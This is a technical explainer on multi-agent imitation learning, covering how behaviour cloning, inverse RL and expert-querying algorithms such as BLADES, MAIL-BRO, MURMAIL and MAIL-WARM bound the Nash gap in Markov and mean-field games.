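The expert plays the safe actions in s₁, so neither player can profit by going there. The demonstrations never include s₁, so a learner might have the players choose a₁ and b₁ there. Then player 2 can deviate in s₀, keep playing b₁ in s₁ and collect H − 2 from player 1. Player 1 can collect the same amount from player 2 by deviating in s₀ and switching to a₂ in s₁. With H = 100, each could take 98 from the other, so the Nash gap is 196 if defined as the sum over the players, or 98 if defined as the maximum.

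Randomizing doesn't solve the problem. The demonstrations are the same whichever of player 1's three actions is safe, so in at least one of the three possible games, the learner's policy for player 1 plays the safe action with probability at most 1/3. Player 2 has an action (b₂ in the table) that beats both unsafe actions, so in that game player 2 can earn at least 2/3 · (H − 2) by deviating, or about 65 when H is 100.

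Freihaut and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound of 1/(1−γ) on the expected Nash gap, which corresponds to H. Their proof assumes that an opponent can fully exploit every unsafe choice by either player, but this isn't true of every policy in this game. For example, player 2 can never lose with b₂. The growth in proportion to H is therefore better supported than the exact constant. They also simulated a simplified seven-state version of the game with a discount factor of 0.9. Averaged over 1,000 runs, cloning did not reduce the Nash gap.

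Both constructions exploit the fact that, in equilibrium, deviating is often unprofitable because of how the players would respond. If the prospect of that response deters everyone from deviating, the response never appears in the data.

### When knowing the transitions helps

The two games differ in what a learner could do if it knew the transition rule but not the rewards, for instance because it had a good simulator.

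In the game of Tang and colleagues, this knowledge would be enough. The learner can identify s₁ as unfamiliar and s₄ as part of the expert's path, then search for actions in s₁ that return the group to s₄ even if one agent keeps deviating. Having both agents play a₃ does this, because neither agent can produce the combination that leads to s₃ by deviating alone. Freihaut and colleagues point out that a learner that chooses this action has a Nash gap of zero. The expert would also have chosen it, although the demonstrations never show this.

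Returning to familiar states is not safe in every game, because a deviating agent may profit from the detour itself or from the state where the group rejoins the expert's path.

In the zero-sum game, the agents cannot return from s₁ to the demonstrated states. Each of the nine action pairs in s₁ leads to a different state, and none of these states appears in the demonstrations. We can think of the three possible games as having the same transitions but different rewards in those nine states. A learner who knows the transitions still has no reason to prefer one of the nine states over another.

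This makes the zero-sum result the stronger of the two. A simulator would not solve the problem in the zero-sum game, whereas the earlier theorem could be read as a warning about learning without one. An offline learner in the zero-sum game lacks the expert's response in s₁, and can get it only from demonstrations that include s₁ or by asking the expert.

### Full coverage is not enough if the actions are missing

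If the demonstrations do visit every state, an exact copy is safe. Bergerault and colleagues prove this from the fact that the occupancy measure determines the policy wherever the group goes:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / μ(s)

Here μ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, the sum of ρ(s, a) over all joint actions. If the learner and expert have the same ρ, they also have the same μ, so they follow the same policy in every state with μ(s) > 0. If μ(s) > 0 in every state, the learned policy is the expert's policy, and its Nash gap is zero when the expert is a Nash equilibrium.

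The argument requires matching the actions as well as the states. Some imitation methods match only μ, which is convenient when a recording shows where agents went but not what they did. Bergerault and colleagues give an example in which matching μ alone fails even though every policy visits every state.

The game has three states and is equally likely to start in any of them. Two players with the same rewards each choose between a₁ and a₂, and each gets −1 if their choices differ. The expert has both players always play a₁, which earns each player an average of 2/3 per step. The learner has player 1 always play a₁ and player 2 always play a₂. Both policies spend a third of the time in each state, so their state distributions are identical.

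| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Time in each state | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average reward per step | 2/3 | −1 |
| Total with γ = 0.99 | about 67 | −100 |

Player 2 can switch to a₁ alone and restore the expert's behavior, which raises the payoff by 5/3 per step. The Nash gap is therefore at least (5/3)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 167, and no policy in any game can have a Nash gap above 200.

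The value gap in this example is also (5/3)/(1−γ), so the learner fails by the single-agent standard too. This failure differs from the one in the game of Tang and colleagues, where all payoffs matched. It arises because the rewards depend on actions, and a method that ignores actions cannot detect the difference.

When rewards depend only on states, matching the expert's state distribution closes the value gap, because equal state distributions give equal payoffs, but it does not guarantee low regret. A change to the game of Tang and colleagues shows why. Suppose a small fraction of the demonstrations start in each of the states that the expert would otherwise miss, including s₁, so that the demonstrations cover every state. The expert still plays a₃ in s₁ and the learner still plays a₁, but if everyone complies, both choices lead to s₄, so the state distributions and payoffs are identical.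 Agent 1 can still take the group onto the odd path by playing a₂ twice, so the regret remains close to H − 2. A method that also matched actions would detect the difference in s₁.

### Very large populations

All these examples rely on one agent's ability to move the whole group into an unfamiliar state. A single agent has almost no such ability in a very large population, which is the case that mean-field games model. In these games, each agent has its own state and responds to the distribution of the whole population, and a policy is an equilibrium if it is a best response when everyone follows it.

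In 2023, Giorgia Ramponi and colleagues bounded the exploitability of imitation in such games when the population evolves without random shocks. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extended the bounds to games with shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a change in the weather or a political statement that moves a market. It also covered policies that react to the current distribution of the population.

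An imitator trained by cloning loses at most δH² when it joins a population of experts, if rewards lie between −1 and 1. Here δ is the average distance between the imitator's action probabilities and the expert's in states that the expert visits, taken at the step where that average is largest. This is the familiar quadratic bound, which applies because a single imitator doesn't change how the population behaves, so the problem is an ordinary single-agent one.

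The other question is how exploitable the learned policy is if the whole population adopts it. Here small errors can feed on themselves. Slightly wrong actions shift the population a little, the shifted population changes how each agent moves, and this shifts the population further. Let L measure how strongly the transitions depend on the population, so that a shift can grow by a factor of up to 1 + L at each step. For policies that ignore the population, the bounds are

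Cloning: exploitability ≤ δ · [H² + 2(Lᵣ + 1)(1 + L)^H / L²]

Adversarial matching: exploitability ≤ δ′ · [(2Lᵣ + 1)H + 3LH²]

where Lᵣ measures how strongly the rewards depend on the population. Adversarial matching compares how often learner and expert populations visit each state and take each action there, and δ′ is the largest such distance at any step. These are the cases in which the new theorems agree with the 2023 ones. When policies react to the population, their sensitivity adds to L, which makes the growth faster.

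The bound for cloning grows exponentially with the horizon, while the one for adversarial matching grows quadratically. With L = 0.1 and rewards that do not depend on the population, the factors that multiply the imitation error are:

| Horizon | Cloning | Adversarial matching |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 26,000 | 800 |
| 100 | about 2.8 million | 3,100 |

Over 100 steps, exploitability is at most 200, so the cloning bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.00007, while the adversarial bound is informative once δ′ falls below about 0.065. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because a small δ′ means that the learner's population has stayed close to the expert's, which is the hard part of the problem. Cloning measures its error in the expert's population, so δ does not capture how far the learner's population drifts from it.

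These upper bounds do not establish that exploitability grows exponentially under cloning. If δ is zero, the cloning bound is also zero, even if the expert never visits some states, so the game of Tang and colleagues has no counterpart here. An agent that deviates may reach states where the learned policy is arbitrary, but it chooses its own actions there, and the rest of the population behaves as before. The deviating agent therefore faces the same problem as it would among experts, and it has nothing to gain by deviating if the experts are at equilibrium.

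In games with a few agents, problems arise even when the learner copies the demonstrated behavior perfectly. In mean-field games, they arise when the copy is imperfect or the learner lacks information that the expert used. Lambrecht and Laurière tested the effect of missing information in three simulated games: a choice between two congested options, a beach where people want to be near a bar but away from crowds, and a town with two night clubs. They trained one imitator that could observe the population and another that saw only its own state. The second learned the expert's average action and did not react when, for example, the bar became crowded. The imitator that could observe the population did better in every setting they tried, though its payoff advantage was less clear in the night-club game.

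## Judging whether a fixed set of demonstrations is enough

Cloning has a guarantee against deviations if the demonstrations include the states that a deviating agent can lead the group into. The strength of the guarantee depends on which states appear in the data and how often. The crudest test requires the data to include every state in the game, while finer tests require only the states that a deviating agent might have reason to visit.

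### When the expert visits every state

Tang and colleagues call the crudest condition β-coverage. It holds if the expert's policy spends at least a fraction β > 0 of its steps in each state. These fractions add up to 1, so β is at most 1/|S|. In a game with a million states, 1/β is at least a million.

Their bound also depends on how well the expert recovers from mistakes. For a single agent, u was the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a game, agent i may keep deviating while the others return to the expert's policy. A game is therefore u-recoverable if, for every agent i and every deviation φᵢ in the deviation class,

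|Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)| ≤ u

in every state s, for every joint action a and at every step. Here Vᵢ(s) is agent i's expected future payoff when it applies φᵢ and the others follow the expert. Qᵢ(s, a) is the same payoff if the group first takes the joint action a.

For the traffic light that keeps working after a collision, u is 1.5 if a driver's deviation may depend only on the color of the light. For instance, a collision gives a driver −1 on a morning that is worth 1/2 on average, a difference of 1.5. But u can be much larger if the deviation may also depend on the state. A driver could obey the light until the first collision and then always do the opposite. Each later morning would be worth −1/2 instead of 1/2, so one collision would lower the driver's total reward by about H. The definition includes this deviation even though nobody would gain from it.

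If J-BC has imitation error ε, Tang and colleagues prove that its regret gap is at most of order

εuH / β

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose agent i deviates from the learned policy. Each state takes up at most all of the group's time, and the expert spends at least a share β there. The learner's average error in the states that the group now visits is therefore at most ε/β.
2. Compare this group with one in which agent i applies the same deviation to the expert's policy. By the swapped form of the performance difference lemma, each error costs an amount of order u, so the payoffs differ by at most order (ε/β) · u · H.
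3. The same argument bounds the ordinary loss of payoff when nobody deviates. Adding the two bounds gives the result.

Coverage is what allows cloning to use the swapped lemma, at the price of the factor 1/β.

Suppose one recorded episode in a hundred starts in the dented state, so β = 0.01. In that state, the learner from the earlier example still always lets driver 1 go, at a total variation distance of 1/2 from the expert, so ε is only 0.005. But driver 1's gain from ignoring red lights over 100 mornings only falls from about 48 to 47.5 on average over all episodes. With u = 1.5, the formula gives 0.005 · 1.5 · 100 / 0.01 = 75.

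Tang and colleagues also construct a game to show that their bound is tight, but there β stands for the chance of visiting a state at one particular step. If we measure β as a share of all H steps, as their definition requires, the game's regret gap is of order εu/β, which is smaller than the bound by a factor of H. The regret gap in the junction game includes this factor because the drivers stay in the dented state for the rest of the episode.

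The factor 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon. If a state can be reached only through ten consecutive moves that the expert makes with probability 1/10 each, it appears in about one episode in ten billion.

### Why J-IRL does no better

J-IRL improves on cloning by a factor of H in the value gap. Its regret-gap bound has the same order as cloning's, εuH/β, and requires a complete reward class.

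With a complete class, a small mismatch ε means that the learner's occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The learner then visits each state about as often as the expert does, so its cloning error must also be small, since very different actions would make the occupancy measures differ. When error is measured in total variation distance, the cloning error is at most ε, so the bound for J-BC also applies to J-IRL.

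The learner that always lets driver 1 go in the dented state shows why a simulator does not help:

| | J-BC | J-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation error ε | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Bound on the value gap | 100 | 1 |
| Actual value gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual regret gap | 47.5 | 47.5 |

The policy is the same in both columns. Driver 2 loses 50 in one episode out of a hundred, an average loss of 0.5, which is close to J-IRL's bound of 1. (The bound for J-BC is 2εH² because rewards range from −1 to 1.) But J-IRL runs the group in the simulator with everyone complying, so the group reaches the dented state no more often than the expert does, and a serious error there adds little to the mismatch.

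### Reweighting the demonstrations

A simulator is more useful if the learner also runs it with one agent deviating. MALICE, an algorithm that Tang and colleagues adapted from the single-agent method ALICE, does this to find out which demonstrations matter most. It minimizes the loss

maxᵢ max_φᵢ E[ w(s) · ℓ(π_E(s), π(s)) ]

where the expectation is over the states in the demonstrations, and ℓ measures the distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. The weight w(s) is the share of time that the group spends in s when agent i applies φᵢ to the current policy, divided by the share that the expert spends there. The algorithm works in rounds:

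1. For every agent and every deviation, run the current policy with that deviation in the simulator and record the states.
2. Use these records to weight the demonstrations, and take the loss under the worst deviation.
3. Update the policy with a no-regret algorithm on the losses from all rounds so far.
4. After the last round, return the policy that does best on validation data.

The weights turn an average over the expert's states into an average over the states a deviation leads to. A final policy with a reweighted loss of ε therefore has a regret gap at most of order εuH. Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order and present the algorithm as a way to avoid the factor 1/β.

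The factor disappears from the formula mostly because ε now measures the reweighted loss instead of the cloning error. In the junction example, a driver who ignores red lights spends about 98 percent of the time in the dented state, compared with 1 percent for the expert, so each dented morning gets a weight of about 98. The reweighted loss is 98 · 0.01 · 1/2 = 0.49, compared with a cloning error of 0.005. The new bound is 0.49 · 1.5 · 100 = 73.5, almost the same as before.

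Rare states also require as many demonstrations as before. To estimate the light's probabilities to within about 0.005, a learner needs about 10,000 mornings. A hundred episodes provide that many clean mornings, but only about a hundred dented ones. To be as accurate in the dented state, the learner needs about 10,000 episodes, which is 1/β times as many.

If the policy is a table, reweighting does not change the result, because the best estimate in each state does not depend on the state's weight. MALICE can help when a neural network shares parameters among states and cannot fit all of them equally well. With reweighting, the network fits the states that deviations lead to more closely and other states less closely.

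The search over deviations is a more serious obstacle. A deviation assigns an action to each combination of a state and a recommended action, so an agent with |Aᵢ| actions has |Aᵢ|^(|S| · |Aᵢ|) possible deviations. Each driver at the junction has 2⁴ = 16. With 20 states and three actions, an agent has 3⁶⁰, or about 4 · 10²⁸. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the computation MALICE requires is therefore exponential in the number of states, and that MALICE has no bound on the number of demonstrations. Tang and colleagues leave practical approximations to future work.

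### Counting only the states that matter

β-coverage demands data on states that no single agent can reach, and on others that no agent would want to reach. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues replace it with a concentrability coefficient, which compares how often a deviation visits a state with how often the data do. They consider two-player zero-sum games with a Nash expert. Let μ_E be the expert policy of player 1 and ν_E that of player 2, and let ρₕ(s) be the share of demonstrations that are in state s at step h.

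Suppose player 2 switches to a best response ν* to μ_E. The ratio for state s at step h is the probability of being in s at step h under (μ_E, ν*), divided by ρₕ(s). Player 1's best responses to ν_E give ratios in the same way. The coefficient C(μ_E, ν_E) is the largest ratio across both players, all states and all steps. It equals 1 if the demonstrations follow the equilibrium and neither player has a best response that changes how likely the players are to be in each state at each step.

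The second coefficient, Cmax, covers more deviations. It includes every policy of player 2 that is a best response to some policy of player 1, good or bad, and likewise with the roles reversed. The visits still come from games where the other player follows the expert. The wider set matters because an opponent will respond to the learned policy, which could be almost anything in states without data.

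Cmax yields a guarantee for cloning. The proof bounds each player's error in the states that the opponent's best response leads to. Changing to the states in the demonstrations multiplies this error by at most Cmax, and a counting argument bounds the result. The number of trajectories sufficient for a Nash gap of at most g is, up to constants and logarithms,

N ≈ H⁴ · |S| · A_max · Cmax² / g²

where A_max is the size of the larger action set. For a game with 10 steps, 10 states and two actions, Cmax = 10 and g = 1, this is 20 million trajectories. The formula is more useful for scaling than for planning. For example, it implies that a tenfold increase in Cmax may require a hundred times as much data.

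Freihaut and colleagues had hoped that the smaller coefficient, C(μ_E, ν_E), might be enough, but their argument fails because the learned policy does not approach the expert's in states that the data never include. They had reasoned that the learned policy would approach the expert's as the data grow, so the best responses to it should be those to the expert.

### A game with three states

A few months later, Freihaut and colleagues settled the question in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* with a very small game. Play starts in s₁, where only player 2's action matters. If player 2 chooses b₁, the players go to s₂ and all later rewards are 0. If player 2 chooses b₂, they go to s₃ and play a version of Matching Pennies at every remaining step. In one such version, player 2 pays player 1 these amounts:

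| In s₃ | Player 2: b₁ | Player 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a₁ | 1.5 | −1 |
| Player 1: a₂ | −1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, each player chooses their first action with probability 4/9, and player 1 wins 1/9 per step on average. With H = 100, player 2 would lose an average of 99/9 = 11 by going to s₃. Player 2 therefore always chooses b₁ in s₁, and the demonstrations never include s₃. No best response to the expert by either player leads to s₃, so C(μ_E, ν_E) = 1, the best possible value.

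Suppose the learner has player 1 always choose a₁ in s₃. Player 2 can then go to s₃ and choose b₂ every time, winning 1 per step and 99 in total. Freihaut and colleagues call this deviation irrational because it would lose against an equilibrium player, but it wins against this learner, and Cmax includes it. Cmax is infinite because it divides the deviation's frequency of visits to s₃ by that state's share of the data, which is zero.

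This game does not defeat every learner. A cloned table that assigns equal probabilities in unvisited states is safe here, because an even mix earns player 1 at least 0 per step whatever player 2 does. Freihaut and colleagues' proof measures how much the players could exploit each other once they are in s₃, which overlooks that player 2 may have no reason to go there. Different payoffs in s₃ repair the argument:

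| In s₃ | Player 2: b₁ | Player 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a₁ | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Player 1: a₂ | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Player 1 should now choose a₁ with probability 3/4, which earns 0.05 per step. In a second version of the game, the rows trade places and the right probability is 1/4. The expert avoids s₃ in both versions, so the demonstrations are identical. If the learner mixes evenly, player 2 can win 0.2 per step in either version. Any other mix loses even more in one of them. For every offline learner there is thus a version with a Nash gap of at least 0.2 · (H − 1), or about 20 when H is 100, no matter how many equilibrium demonstrations it has. (Freihaut and colleagues state a bound of (H − 1)/60.)

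Similar payoffs show how much data a learner needs if some demonstrations do reach s₃, perhaps because the person recording them started a few episodes there. Let the two versions be closer together, with right probabilities of 1/2 + x and 1/2 − x, and let the game end after one step in s₃. A learner that cannot tell the versions apart can lose about x. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/x² observations in s₃, just as it does for two slightly biased coins. With x = 0.05, the requirement depends on how often s₃ appears:

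| Share of demonstrations that reach s₃ | C(μ_E, ν_E) | Cmax | Order of trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | No number is enough |
| 1 percent | 1.01 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2 | 800 |

C(μ_E, ν_E) is lowest where learning is impossible. The last column is Cmax/x², the pattern behind Freihaut and colleagues' general lower bound. Under that bound, for any offline method, there is a game in which a Nash gap of order g requires at least on the order of Cmax/g² trajectories.

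They conclude that cloning is rate-optimal, meaning that no offline method can improve on its dependence on g. Halving the Nash gap takes about four times as many demonstrations with cloning and, in the worst case, with any other offline method. The claim does not extend to the other factors. Cloning's upper bound contains Cmax² while the lower bound contains only Cmax, and the upper bound also contains H⁴ · |S| · A_max. A better method or a better proof might therefore reduce the data requirement considerably.

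### Features that carry over between states

The lower bound assumes that nothing about s₃ can be learned from behavior in familiar states. In practice, an unfamiliar state often resembles states in the demonstrations. Viano and colleagues use this similarity in linear Markov games, where d known features describe each pair of a state and an agent's action. If the other agents follow the expert, the agent's expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are both weighted sums of these features.

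Their coefficient, C_φ,max, compares features instead of states. Let v be the average feature vector at some step when one agent plays a best response to some policy and the others follow the expert. Let Λ be the average of φφᵀ in the demonstrations, where φ is the feature vector of a recorded state and action. The coefficient is the largest value of

√(vᵀ Λ⁻¹ v)

over all such best responses, steps and agents. It is large if a deviation produces combinations of features that the data rarely contain.

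For example, suppose that half of the recorded steps have the features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). A deviation leads to an unseen state with the features (0.2, 0.8), which behaves like a blend of the two recorded kinds. The coefficient would be infinite with a separate table entry for each state, but with these features it is √(0.2²/0.5 + 0.8²/0.5) ≈ 1.2. It would be about 8 if only 1 percent of the recorded steps had the features (0, 1).

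Viano and colleagues prove that cloning reaches a Nash gap of g with a number of trajectories of order

H⁵ · C_φ,max² · d · B² / g²

up to logarithmic factors, where B limits the size of the unknown weights. The number of states does not appear. In the example, the rarer feature would raise the data requirement by a factor of about 47.

The features must be rich enough to describe the game and approximate the expert's policy, without separating states that are alike. Giving every state and action the same single feature would lower the coefficient to 1, its minimum, but that feature could describe the game only if the next state never depended on the current state or action. In a small grid game, Viano and colleagues found that cloning succeeded with features learned by a linear network but failed with a table and with a set of hand-designed features. They could not predict from the theory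 which features would work, and they leave estimating C_φ,max as an open problem.

### Experts with stable best responses

Coverage matters less if an agent's best policy hardly depends on what the others do. The extreme case is a dominant strategy, which is a best response to every policy of the other agents. For example, a driver's fastest route might be the same whatever traffic the other drivers cause. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if every agent's expert policy is dominant, then

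NashGap(π) ≤ 2nε / (1−γ)²

or 2nεH² with a finite horizon. As in their bound on the value gap, n is the number of agents, and ε is the largest cloning error of any agent, measured as a sum of absolute differences.

The bound needs no coverage condition because each agent's expert policy is a best response to the other agents' learned policies. This keeps the group close to the demonstrated states, where the cloning error is measured. With two agents, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 40, while the largest possible gap is 200. To guarantee a gap of at most 10, ε must be at most 0.00025. In the three-state game, player 2's choice in s₁ is not dominant, because whether b₂ is the better action depends on how player 1 plays in s₃.

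To cover cases in between, Bergerault and colleagues define a form of best-response continuity. A game is δ-continuous at the expert's equilibrium if small errors by the other agents, at most ε on average in the expert's states, can move an agent's best response by at most δ(ε) in those same states. They then show that

NashGap(π) ≤ (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1−γ)²

Dominant strategies are the case δ = 0, and the largest possible value of δ is 2. The finite-horizon bound contains the term δ(ε) · H², and the Nash gap can never exceed 2H, so the bound is informative only if δ(ε) is below 2/H. Over 100 steps, that threshold is 0.02, which means best responses can hardly change.

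Many games fail this test, including some where agents gain little by deviating. Suppose each expert driver decides whether to go by tossing a private coin, and the clone of driver 2 goes on 49 percent of mornings. Driver 1's only best response is now to always go, which can be far from the expert's coin toss, so the bound is useless. But switching raises driver 1's total payoff over 100 mornings by only 1. The bound measures how far the best response moves, which may have little to do with how much an agent gains by changing.

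Covering every state does not guarantee continuity either. In another example by Bergerault and colleagues, a long chain of states leads to one where player 2's action decides whether player 1 earns 1 or −1. The expert visits that state so rarely that a complete error there barely affects ε, but the error reverses player 1's best response in every state.

Bergerault and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus makes best responses smoother. With a bonus of strength λ = 1 on each morning's choice, driver 1's best response to a clone that goes 49 percent of the time is to go about 50.5 percent of the time instead of always. The guarantee then applies to agents who value randomness in this way, but a real opponent who cares only about payoff could still gain more.

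Cloning is not guaranteed to work well when each expert policy is the unique best response to the other, although Freihaut and colleagues originally expected it to. Such uniqueness, which can occur in entropy-regularized games, gives C(μ_E, ν_E) = 1. But in the three-state game, player 2's only best choice in s₁ is b₁, and it stops being best once the learner plays badly in s₃. The expert's policy would also have to remain the best response whatever the others do in states without data. This holds, for instance, if a driver can leave the demonstrated routes only by paying a toll that exceeds any possible saving. Entropy-regularized experts have a different advantage. They take every action with some probability, so every state that a deviating agent can reach eventually appears in the data, though some may be extremely rare.

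### A checklist for a dataset

A developer could use Cmax to determine how much data cloning needs, but Freihaut and colleagues report that Cmax is difficult to compute even in simple grid games. The computation involves best responses to every possible policy, and those depend on rewards that an imitator does not know. Bergerault and colleagues prove that even when the rewards and transitions are known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given mismatch in occupancy measures is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

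A developer can still check a dataset in stages:

1. Decide whether the agents can deviate. If they will always comply, the bounds on the value gap are sufficient and the remaining checks are unnecessary.
2. Confirm that the data record actions as well as states. Matching states alone can leave a large Nash gap even if the expert visits every state.
3. Count how often each state appears at each step, and look at the smallest counts instead of the average. If the expert chooses evenly between two actions, 100 visits give its probabilities to within about 5 percentage points and 10,000 visits to within about half a point.
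4. Find out which rare or missing states one agent can reach alone. With a simulator, train each agent in turn to reach such a state while the others follow the learned policy. This requires no knowledge of the true rewards. If an agent reaches a state with probability 0.9 and the data include it in 1 percent of episodes, the ratio is 90. The result is only a guide to Cmax, since the others may not act like the expert along the way and the agent may have no reason to make the trip.
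5. For each state found in this way, ask whether an agent could profit from going there. Dominant strategies rule this out, as does a detour that costs more than anything the agent could earn afterwards. A small C(μ_E, ν_E) does not.
6. If the learner uses features, compute φᵀΛ⁻¹φ for the states and actions on the way to the missing states. A large value means that the data say little about them. A small value is reassuring only if the features describe the game well.
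7. If gaps remain, collect demonstrations that start in the missing states. In two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues also suggest recording several equilibria, which helps if they visit different states. It would not help in the three-state game, where every equilibrium avoids s₃. In other games it can do harm. If half of the junction data show driver 1 always going and half show driver 2 always going, separate cloning produces private coins.

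If an agent can profitably reach a state missing from the data, and no known feature links that state to familiar ones, more demonstrations of the same kind will not help. The developer then has to ask the expert what to do in that state.

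## Querying the expert in states it never visited

If the demonstrations don't show what the expert does after a collision, a developer can sometimes put the agents in that state and ask the expert what to do. For example, a developer who still has the earlier version of a routing app can give it an invented traffic jam and record the routes it recommends. With enough answers, a learner can approximate an equilibrium from poor demonstrations or from none. The algorithms that do this differ mainly in how they choose which states to ask about.

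### Why answers can replace coverage

Cloning needs coverage because the learner can measure its error only in the demonstrated states, while a deviating agent can lead the group to other states. A learner that can query the expert can instead run the group with one agent deviating and ask the expert about the states the group reaches. It can then measure its error in those states, which removes the factor of 1/β or Cmax.

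For example, in the zero-sum game where each player has one safe action in s₁, a single query there reveals both safe actions, which the learner could not identify from any number of equilibrium demonstrations.

Queries also help with states that are merely rare. If one in a hundred recorded episodes of the junction game starts in the dented state, collecting 10,000 dented mornings takes about 10,000 episodes. Having driver 1 ignore red lights in a simulator reduces that to about 102 episodes.

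The theorems assume that all the expert's answers come from one fixed policy, usually an equilibrium of the whole game. A human expert who has never had a collision may have to guess what they would do after one, and the guess may not fit the rest of their policy.

### BLADES: asking under every deviation

Tang and colleagues extended DAgger to games with an algorithm called BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions). DAgger asks about the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, and BLADES adds the states that a deviating agent could lead to. It works in rounds:

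1. Train a first joint policy on the demonstrations.
2. For every agent and every deviation, run the current policy with that deviation and record the states.
3. Ask the expert what it would recommend in each of those states.
4. For each deviation, compute the average distance between the expert's and the learner's recommendations. The loss is the largest of these averages.
5. Update the policy with a no-regret algorithm on the losses from all rounds so far, and repeat from step 2.
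6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

MALICE minimizes the same kind of loss, but has to estimate it by reweighting demonstrations.

If the final policy has a loss of ε in the states it reaches under its own worst deviation, its regret gap is at most of order εuH, where u is again the most damage one wrong joint action can do when the others return to the expert's policy. The proof resembles the one for cloning under β-coverage, but without the factor 1/β, because the learner measures ε in the states that deviations lead to. The same ε also gives a bound on the value gap, because obeying every recommendation counts as a deviation. Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order.

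With 10,000 answers from the expert in each of the junction's two states, a learner can estimate the traffic light's probabilities to within about 0.005. Taking that error as ε, with u = 1.5 and H = 100 mornings, εuH is 0.75. By comparison, a driver could gain about 48 by deviating from the policy of the learner that always lets driver 1 go after a collision.

Step 2 is the hard part because the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states, as it does for MALICE. Tang and colleagues also don't say how many answers the expert must give to reduce the loss to ε.

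BLADES copies joint recommendations, so it can imitate a correlated expert such as the traffic light. The later algorithms learn a separate policy for each player and assume that the expert is a Nash equilibrium. Their main results are for two-player zero-sum games.

### MAIL-BRO: asking where a best response leads

The Nash gap depends only on what each player could earn with a best response, so there is no need to try every deviation. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues use this in MAIL-BRO, which relies on a best-response oracle. Given one player's policy, the oracle returns a best response for the other player. Each round has four steps:

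1. Ask the oracle for player 2's best response to player 1's current policy μ.
2. Play these two policies against each other and pick one of the states they visit, s.
3. Ask the expert for one action that it would take as player 1 in s.
4. Make that action more likely under μ in s, and the other actions less likely. Then do the same with the players' roles reversed.

If the expert answers with action a′, step 4 multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(−η · [μ(a | s) − 1{a = a′}]) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The learning rate is η, and 1{a = a′} is 1 if a is the expert's answer and 0 otherwise. Because the expert draws a′ from its own policy μ_E, the bracket is on average μ(a | s) − μ_E(a | s). The learner therefore moves toward the expert's probabilities even though it sees only one action at a time.

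After the last round, MAIL-BRO returns the pair of policies from a round chosen at random. Let g be the target Nash gap, S the number of states and A the size of the larger action set. Freihaut and colleagues prove that the expected Nash gap is at most g after a number of rounds of order

H⁴ · S · A² / g⁴

up to logarithms. The fourth power of g comes from two square roots. The proof bounds the Nash gap by the square root of the learner's average squared error, and that average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

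The oracle is a strong assumption because a best response depends on rewards that the imitator doesn't know. A developer could perhaps hire skilled opponents who know their own rewards and can find the weaknesses of each new policy, but the developer would need them in every round.

### MURMAIL: asking where learner and expert differ most

MURMAIL, from the same paper, replaces the best response with an opponent that the learner can train on its own. Instead of the game's reward, this opponent receives the squared distance between the learner's and expert's policies in each state s, Σₐ (μ_E(a | s) − μ(a | s))², so it is trained to reach states where the two differ most. No best response can lead to more error than an opponent that maximizes error, so a small error against this opponent also bounds the Nash gap.

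The learner doesn't know μ_E, but it can estimate the reward by asking the expert for two independent actions in the same state, a′ and a″:

1{a′ = a″} − 2μ(a′ | s) + Σₐ μ(a | s)²

This estimate equals the squared distance on average. In the three-state game where player 2 can avoid s₃, suppose the expert would choose a₁ in s₃ with probability 3/4 while the learner mixes evenly. The squared distance is (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 1/8. The estimate is 1/2 when the expert's two answers agree, which has probability 5/8, and −1/2 when they differ, so its average is 1/8. If the learner has already copied player 1 in the other states, the exploring opponent earns a reward only in s₃ and learns to go there.

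In the same game, MAIL-BRO would stop querying the expert at s₃ as soon as the learner chose a₁ with probability between 0.7 and 0.8. In that range, player 2 would lose by going to s₃, so the best response avoids it and the Nash gap is already zero. Because MURMAIL does not have access to the rewards, it keeps sending player 2 to s₃ as long as it detects any difference between the learner and the expert there.

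Training the opponent is a reinforcement learning problem for a single agent, which MURMAIL has to solve for each player in every round. Freihaut and colleagues' bound has as many rounds as MAIL-BRO's, each with a number of training steps of order H⁸ · S³ · A³ / g⁴. Every training step requires answers from the expert, so the total is of order

H¹² · S⁴ · A⁵ / g⁸

All the computation is polynomial, unlike that of BLADES.

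### MAIL-WARM: exploring first, then cloning

MURMAIL has to retrain its opponent in every round because the opponent's reward changes with the learner's policy. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, by Freihaut and colleagues, removes this dependence. Before learning any policy, its algorithm, MAIL-WARM, collects data from every state that one player can reach against the expert. To collect data on player 2, it has the expert play as player 2 against a program playing as player 1.

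The exploration phase has four steps:

1. For each state s and step h, give the program a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. This reward has nothing to do with the game's real rewards.
2. Train the program on this reward for N₀ episodes against the expert, and keep all N₀ policies that it tries. Change each of them so that it acts uniformly at random from step h on.
3. Put the policies for all S · H targets into one pool.
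4. Draw a policy from the pool at random, play one episode against the expert, and record the states and the expert's actions. Do this N times.

The algorithm then repeats these steps with the roles reversed, to collect data on player 1.

In the cloning phase, the algorithm applies ordinary behavior cloning to a better dataset, fitting each player's policy to the expert's recorded actions with the logarithmic loss.

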